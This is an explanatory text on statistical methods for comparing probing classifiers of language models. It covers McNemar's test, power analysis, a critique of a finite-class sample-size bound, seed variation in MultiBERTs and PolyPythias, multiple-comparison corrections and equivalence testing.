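Some test examples are easy for any probe, and others have wrong labels that no good probe predicts. When two probes answer the same examples, the mix of easy and mislabeled ones affects both scores alike, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference between them. Suppose two probes score 90 and 88 percent. If each has a separate test set of 1,000 examples, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points. If they share one test set of 1,000 examples, and on 100 of those exactly one probe is right, the standard error is 1.0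 percentage point.

McNemar's test uses only the examples on which one probe is right and the other is wrong. Let n₁₀ be the number that only probe A gets right and n₀₁ the number that only probe B gets right. If the probes are equally good, each of these examples is like a coin flip, so n₀₁ − n₁₀ averages zero and has a variance of n₀₁ + n₁₀. The test statistic is

(n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Here are two invented cases with 1,000 test examples and the same two-point gap:

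| Only A right | Only B right | Gap | Statistic | p-value | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.046 | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| 150 | 130 | 2.0 | 1.43 | 0.23 | −1.3 to 5.3 |

The second pair of probes disagrees far more often, so chance could more easily produce a surplus of 20 right answers.

The first result is borderline. An exact version of the test, which computes the coin-flip probabilities directly, gives a p-value of 0.057, so the researcher should choose which version to use before she sees the counts. She should also put counts into the formula. Papers often print it with proportions, but using 0.06 and 0.04 would give a test statistic of 0.004 instead of 4.0.

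McNemar's test requires each answer to be either right or wrong. For other metrics, a researcher can use a randomisation test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied to machine translation in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The researcher swaps the two systems' outputs on a random subset of the test examples, recomputes the gap between their scores, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the original gap.

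Both tests treat the test examples as independent, but words from the same sentence are not independent, and neither are ten-second windows from one patient's brain recording. In the EEG study with two test patients, thousands of windows could make a gap look precise even though it might not hold for a third patient. When examples are grouped like this, the researcher should swap or resample whole sentences or whole patients.

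### How likely the test is to find a real difference

A Type I error is a significant result when there is no real difference, and the significance level sets how often that happens. A Type II error is a failure to detect a real difference. Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, includes power analysis because NLP researchers rarely used it.

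Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation:

1. Assume a true gap and a rate of agreement between the two models.
2. Draw an imaginary test set of the planned size from these assumptions.
3. Run the planned significance test on it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the result is significant in the right direction.

In their example, two models agree on 90 percent of examples (both right or both wrong), and the new one is two percentage points more accurate. Only the new model is therefore right on 6 percent of examples, and only the old one on 4 percent. The power is about 25 percent with 500 test examples and nearly 80 percent with 2,000. The invented counts of 60 and 40 are the expected counts for 1,000 examples under these assumptions. Their test statistic of 4.0 barely exceeds the significance threshold of 3.84, so with 1,000 examples the test would detect the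 difference only about half the time.

Low power also distorts the significant results. With 500 examples, only an unusually large gap can reach significance, so the significant gaps in this example average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 examples, they average 1.1 times the true gap. At very low power, the worse model sometimes scores significantly higher.

A standard approximation replaces the simulation in simple cases. For 80 percent power, the true gap g must be about 2.8 times its standard error. If d is the share of examples on which only one probe is right, the standard error is about √(d/n), so the test set needs about

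n = 7.84 × d / g²

examples, with d and g as fractions. For a two-point gap, this gives 1,960 examples when d is 10 percent and about 5,500 when it is 28 percent, as in the second invented case. The same formula gives the smallest gap that a given test set can reliably detect. The last column here assumes that d is 10 percent:

| Probing task | Test examples | Smallest gap with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
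| Tense, from Conneau and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.9 points |
| Comparing ages (oLMpics, a suite of reasoning tasks) | 500 | 4.0 points |
| Marathi parts of speech | 448 | 4.2 points |
| Choosing between words like "always" and "never" (oLMpics) | 280 | 5.3 points |

The Marathi figure is optimistic, because the 448 examples are words from a much smaller number of sentences.

Standard benchmarks also have too few test examples to reliably detect small improvements. SST-2, a sentiment dataset, has 1,821 test examples, and Card and colleagues estimate that a new model would have to beat the best model at the time by 1.02 points for a test to have 80 percent power. The papers they surveyed claimed an average improvement of 0.57 points.

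A researcher has to estimate d and g before running the test, and the probes' answers on validation data are a good basis for both estimates. Card and colleagues found that, among models submitted to the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0, accuracy gaps on validation and test data had a correlation of 0.99, as did rates of agreement. Calculating power afterwards from the test result adds no information, because the answer is only another form of the p-value.

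### From a pilot study to a dataset size

Zhu and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing a dataset size. The researcher first gathers a small dataset, runs both probing configurations on it and notes the gap between their scores. She then looks up how many training examples would keep each probe's accuracy within half that gap of the best accuracy its kind of probe could reach. If both probes are that close to their best, the ranking of their observed scores can't contradict the ranking of their best possible scores.

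They tested the procedure on Conneau and colleagues' tasks, with four training examples for every test example. To estimate power, they drew samples from the real test answers, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted the significant results over several probe seeds. The table covers three of their main comparisons and one from their appendix:

| Comparison | Task | Test examples needed for 80% power | Matching training examples | Recommended training examples |
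|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a corrupted BERT | Word order | 256 | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and averaged word vectors | Tense | 4,096 | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| Logistic regression and MLP, on BERT | Word order | More than 16,384 | More than 65,536 | 801,472 to 7,757,460 |
| Logistic regression and MLP, on BERT | Sentence length | 3,072 | 12,288 | 40,001 to 148,437 |

(The word-order task is to detect whether two neighbouring words have changed places. The corrupted BERT had 200 steps of extra training on scrambled text.)

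The first comparison needed little data because the corruption lowered the probe's score by 9 to 15 points. BERT scored only 1 to 5 points higher than the word vectors, so that comparison needed more data. Since the test sets grew in steps of four, the true minimum in each row may be lower than the number given.

The recommended sizes gave enough power in every row with a detectable difference, but they were 3 to 280 times larger than necessary. For the comparison of BERT with word vectors, even the smallest recommended size exceeds the 120,000 examples in Conneau and colleagues' whole dataset.

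The recommended sample size also depends heavily on the pilot study. The gap between BERT and the word vectors was 4.9 points in one pilot and 0.9 in another, so the recommended size varied by a factor of 29. Very small pilots provide almost no evidence about a gap of this size. The smallest pilot found a gap of 3.4 points, but two equally good probes that disagree on 10 percent of examples would differ by an average of about 3.2 points on 64 test examples by chance alone.

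The third comparison, between logistic regression and an MLP, is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it "collapses", a term they define for two identical configurations. But these two probes are different, and the average gap between them was still 1.3 points, or 213 answers, with 16,384 test examples. In a single run with a gap that size, McNemar's test on the full test set would miss significance only if exactly one probe was right on more than 72 percent of the examples, which is implausible for two probes on the same vectors. The low power more likely came from differences between runs. Zhu and colleagues averaged the size of the gap and ignored its direction, so the average could stay at 1.3 points even if logistic regression did better in some runs and the MLP in others.

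### A count of classifiers that is far too small

The recommended sizes come from a theorem about finite sets of classifiers. If a probe comes from a set of |F| possible probes and trains on n examples, its accuracy falls short of the best in the set by at most

√(2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n)

except with probability δ, which Zhu and colleagues set to 10⁻⁸. Setting this bound to half the pilot gap g and solving for n gives

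n = 8 ln(2|F|/δ) / g²

A logistic regression on vectors of D numbers has D + 1 parameters, and a computer typically stores each in 32 bits, which allow 2³² values. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues take |F| to be 2³² × (D + 1). That would be right if the researcher could set only one parameter and leave the others at zero. With all D + 1 parameters free, the choices multiply, and the number of possible probes is

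(2³²)^(D+1) = 2^(32(D+1))

For InferSent, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, Zhu and colleagues calculate that a probe trained on 65,536 examples is within 0.039 of the best possible accuracy. The correct count gives a bound of 1.67, which is uninformative because accuracy can't be off by more than 1. For BERT's 768 dimensions the bound is 0.72, which is also useless for judging gaps of a few points.

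A better theorem tightens the bound, but not enough to make the method useful. Lecture slides from ISTA, an Austrian research institute, give a version that replaces the number of probes with the number of different ways they can label the n training examples. Cover's result gives that number for a linear probe. With 65,536 examples and the same δ, a probe's true error could still exceed its training error by up to 0.37 for BERT and 0.70 for InferSent.

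The recommendations still gave enough power in the experiments because they call for more test examples than McNemar's test needs. With the mistaken count and 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 384/g² training examples and a quarter as many test examples, or 96/g². McNemar's test needs about 7.84 × d/g² test examples, and d can't exceed 1, so the recommended test set is at least 12 times as large as necessary. It could be too small only if the pilot study greatly exaggerated the gap.

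Zhu and colleagues say in the abstract of the Findings of ACL 2022 version that they verified across several case studies that their estimates have sufficient power. These simulations are the main support for the method. A researcher with pilot data can run the same simulations instead of using the theorem, and they also account for how often her two probes disagree.

### What McNemar's test leaves fixed

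McNemar's test compares two finished probes. It estimates how the gap might change with new test examples, but three other things could have turned out differently:

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Covered by McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples | Resample the test set | Yes |
| Training examples for the probe | Retrain the probe on another sample | No |
| Probe seed (starting weights and order of examples) | Retrain the probe with new seeds | No |
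| Encoder seed (starting weights and order of text) | Pretrain the network again | No |

With a large enough test set, McNemar's test would find a significant difference between almost any two networks, including two BERTs that differ only in their seed. The result would be correct, because one network does give slightly better probe scores, but it would not be evidence of a difference between training methods. A researcher who claims that masked language modelling beats causal language modelling needs several networks trained with each.

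Card and colleagues similarly distinguish between comparing two models on a distribution of data and comparing two training algorithms. They analyze only comparisons of models, because too few papers had reported how much results vary between training runs.

Suppose a researcher pretrains S networks with each method and trains P probes on each network. If the sources of variation simply add up, the squared standard error of the gap between methods is about

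2e²/S + 2p²/(SP) + t²

where e is the standard deviation between pretraining runs, p is the standard deviation between probe runs, and t is the standard error due to the test examples. With invented values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 points, the formula gives:

| Networks per method | Probes per network | Test set | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Original | 1.3 |
| 1 | 20 | Original | 1.2 |
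| 5 | 1 | Original | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | Four times larger | 0.6 |

Training 20 probes on one network hardly helps, because it gives a more precise estimate of the smallest source of variation and no information about the largest. The 20 scores lie close together, so a researcher who computes an error bar from them alone will overestimate how precisely they have measured the gap between the two methods.

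Pooling the answers from several seeds causes a similar error. If five pairs of probes each disagree 60 to 40 on the same 1,000 examples, adding up the counts gives 300 to 200 and a McNemar statistic of 20 instead of 4. The statistic is far too large because five pairs tested on the same examples provide no more information about new examples than one pair does.

### Twenty-five BERTs and fifty Pythias

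Few researchers can afford to pretrain a network many times, so some groups have released sets of repeated runs. MultiBERTs, which Sellam and colleagues introduced in 2021, contains 25 networks with BERT's original design, trained with similar settings but different seeds. It also includes 28 checkpoints from earlier in training for each of five networks.

Sellam and colleagues also proposed the Multi-Bootstrap, a procedure that accounts for variation in encoder seeds and test examples together. In outline, the researcher

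1. draws as many seeds as she has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all,
2. draws a test set of the original size in the same way,
3. computes the average gap between the two methods for the chosen seeds and examples, and
4. repeats these steps many times and takes an interval from the spread of the gaps.

If both versions of an encoder come from the same pretraining run, for example before and after some extra training, the researcher samples them as a pair. An unusually good starting network raises both scores, so its effect cancels out in the difference between them, as the effect of an easy test example does.

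Resampling can't make up for having very few runs. With five seeds, the variance among resampled networks is on average only 80 percent of the variance between pretraining runs, so the interval is somewhat too narrow. With one seed, the variance among resampled networks is zero, and the procedure measures only the variation due to the test examples.

For decoder-only models, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs to five existing ones from the Pythia family. This gives ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changes both the starting weights and the way the training text is divided into batches, so the runs can't show which of the two matters more.

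They probed checkpoints from all 50 runs on seven tasks, including parts of speech, named entities, sentiment and topic. Their linear probe read a learned weighted average of all the layers, and its training objective was the probe's codelength. They then tracked three measurements over the course of training:

- the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall
- its codelength relative to that of a probe on the network before training
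- the angle between the probes from one checkpoint and the next, which shows how much the relevant directions moved

The F1 scores began to rise after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and levelled off around step 10,000 on most tasks, although they levelled off less in the smaller models. The codelengths changed at the same points in training. The probes' directions kept changing for longer, and the angle between their directions at successive checkpoints settled at about 20 degrees by the end.

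Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the representations develop in much the same way across seeds and sizes. Averaged over pairs of sizes, the correlation between training curves was 0.99 for F1 and 0.98 for relative codelength. These correlations are good evidence that the models learn at similar times, but weaker evidence that they reach similar final scores. Each curve combines all seven tasks and runs from an untrained network to a finished one, so the curves of any two models that learn the tasks at about the same time will correlate strongly. Two curves could correlate at 0.99 and still end a point or two apart, a difference as large as many of the gaps between encoders in probing studies.

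Two of the ten largest models were clear outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and much lower accuracy on question-answering tasks than the other eight. If one in five runs at that size fails, a researcher who trains one model with each of two methods has a 36 percent chance of at least one failed run. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well, and none of the 40 smaller models met the same criterion for an outlier. But a researcher with only one run per method has no other runs of that method to compare it with, so she may mistake a failed run for a bad method.

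Averages can also be stable while many individual answers differ. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the first seed of the same size. Agreement ended at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. These were the models' own answers, but if probes on different seeds disagree as often, comparisons between separately trained networks will need larger test sets than comparisons between two probes on one network, because the required size grows in proportion to the rate of disagreement, d.

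Released suites can help even a researcher who is comparing two published models with only one training run each. She can run her probe on all ten seeds of a similar Pythia model and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. If it is 0.8 points, two runs of the same method would typically differ by about that much, so she shouldn't attribute a one-point gap between her two models to their training methods. This is only a rough guide, because other architectures and larger models may vary more or less between seeds.

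### Twelve layers, twelve chances

Researchers often compare two encoders at every layer and report the layers at which the difference is significant. With 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent

Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so their results tend to agree and the true figure is lower, though still well above 5 percent.

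The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 12 layers, each p-value must be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and the McNemar statistic must exceed about 8.2 instead of 3.84. A 60 to 40 split of the disagreements is then too small, and the researcher needs about 65 to 35. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large.

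Both corrections are stricter than necessary when the layers are similar. A randomisation test can account for this similarity. The researcher swaps the two encoders' answers on a random subset of test examples, using the same subset for every layer, and records the largest statistic across layers. After thousands of repetitions, she counts a layer as significant only if its original statistic is larger than 95 percent of these maxima. If the layers gave identical answers, this threshold would be about the same as for a single test.

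She can avoid most of the problem by choosing one layer for each encoder on the validation set and testing only that pair. This tests which encoder is better at its best layer. If she chose the layers by their test scores instead, even a test corrected for 12 comparisons would be too lenient, because she would have picked from 144 pairs of layers.

The same reasoning applies to the grid of 24 combinations of encoder, probe and training size, which contains 12 comparisons between the two encoders. Using several probing tasks multiplies that number. The researcher can test the one comparison she chose in advance at the full 5 percent level, and should report the others as exploratory.

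### When the test finds nothing

A p-value above 0.05 means that chance could easily have produced the gap, but the real difference could still be large. In the invented example with disagreements of 150 to 130, the 95 percent interval runs from probe A being 1.3 points worse to it being 5.3 points better. Reporting that the probes "perform equally" would claim much more than the data support.

To test whether two probes perform equally well, a researcher can apply Johny and Sankoorikal's equivalence rule, which uses a margin of three points. Here the 90 percent interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. It includes zero but extends past the margin, so the result shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

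Suppose two other probes answer the same 10,000 examples. The first alone is right on 505 of them, and the second alone on 495. The accuracy gap is 0.1 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.4 to 0.6. This interval lies within a margin of one point, so at that margin the probes are equivalent for new test examples of the same kind. Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If two probes are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 10 percent of examples, a researcher needs about 8,600 test examples for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within one point.

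A significant lead with one probe and a non-significant lead with another do not by themselves show that an encoder's advantage depends on the probe. Suppose encoders A and B are compared on 1,000 examples. With a linear probe, only A is correct on 60 examples and only B on 40, a lead of 2.0 points for A that is significant (test statistic 4.0). With an MLP, the counts are 55 and 45, a lead of 1.0 point that is not significant (test statistic 1.0). The two leads differ by 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 1.4 points if they vary independently, so this difference is not significant.

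The researcher should test that difference directly. For each test example, she scores each encoder under each probe, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. She subtracts B's score from A's under each probe, then subtracts the MLP difference from the linear one. The average of these numbers is the interaction, and their spread gives its standard error. Because all four probes classify the same examples, this standard error also accounts for any correlation between A's leads over B under the two probes.
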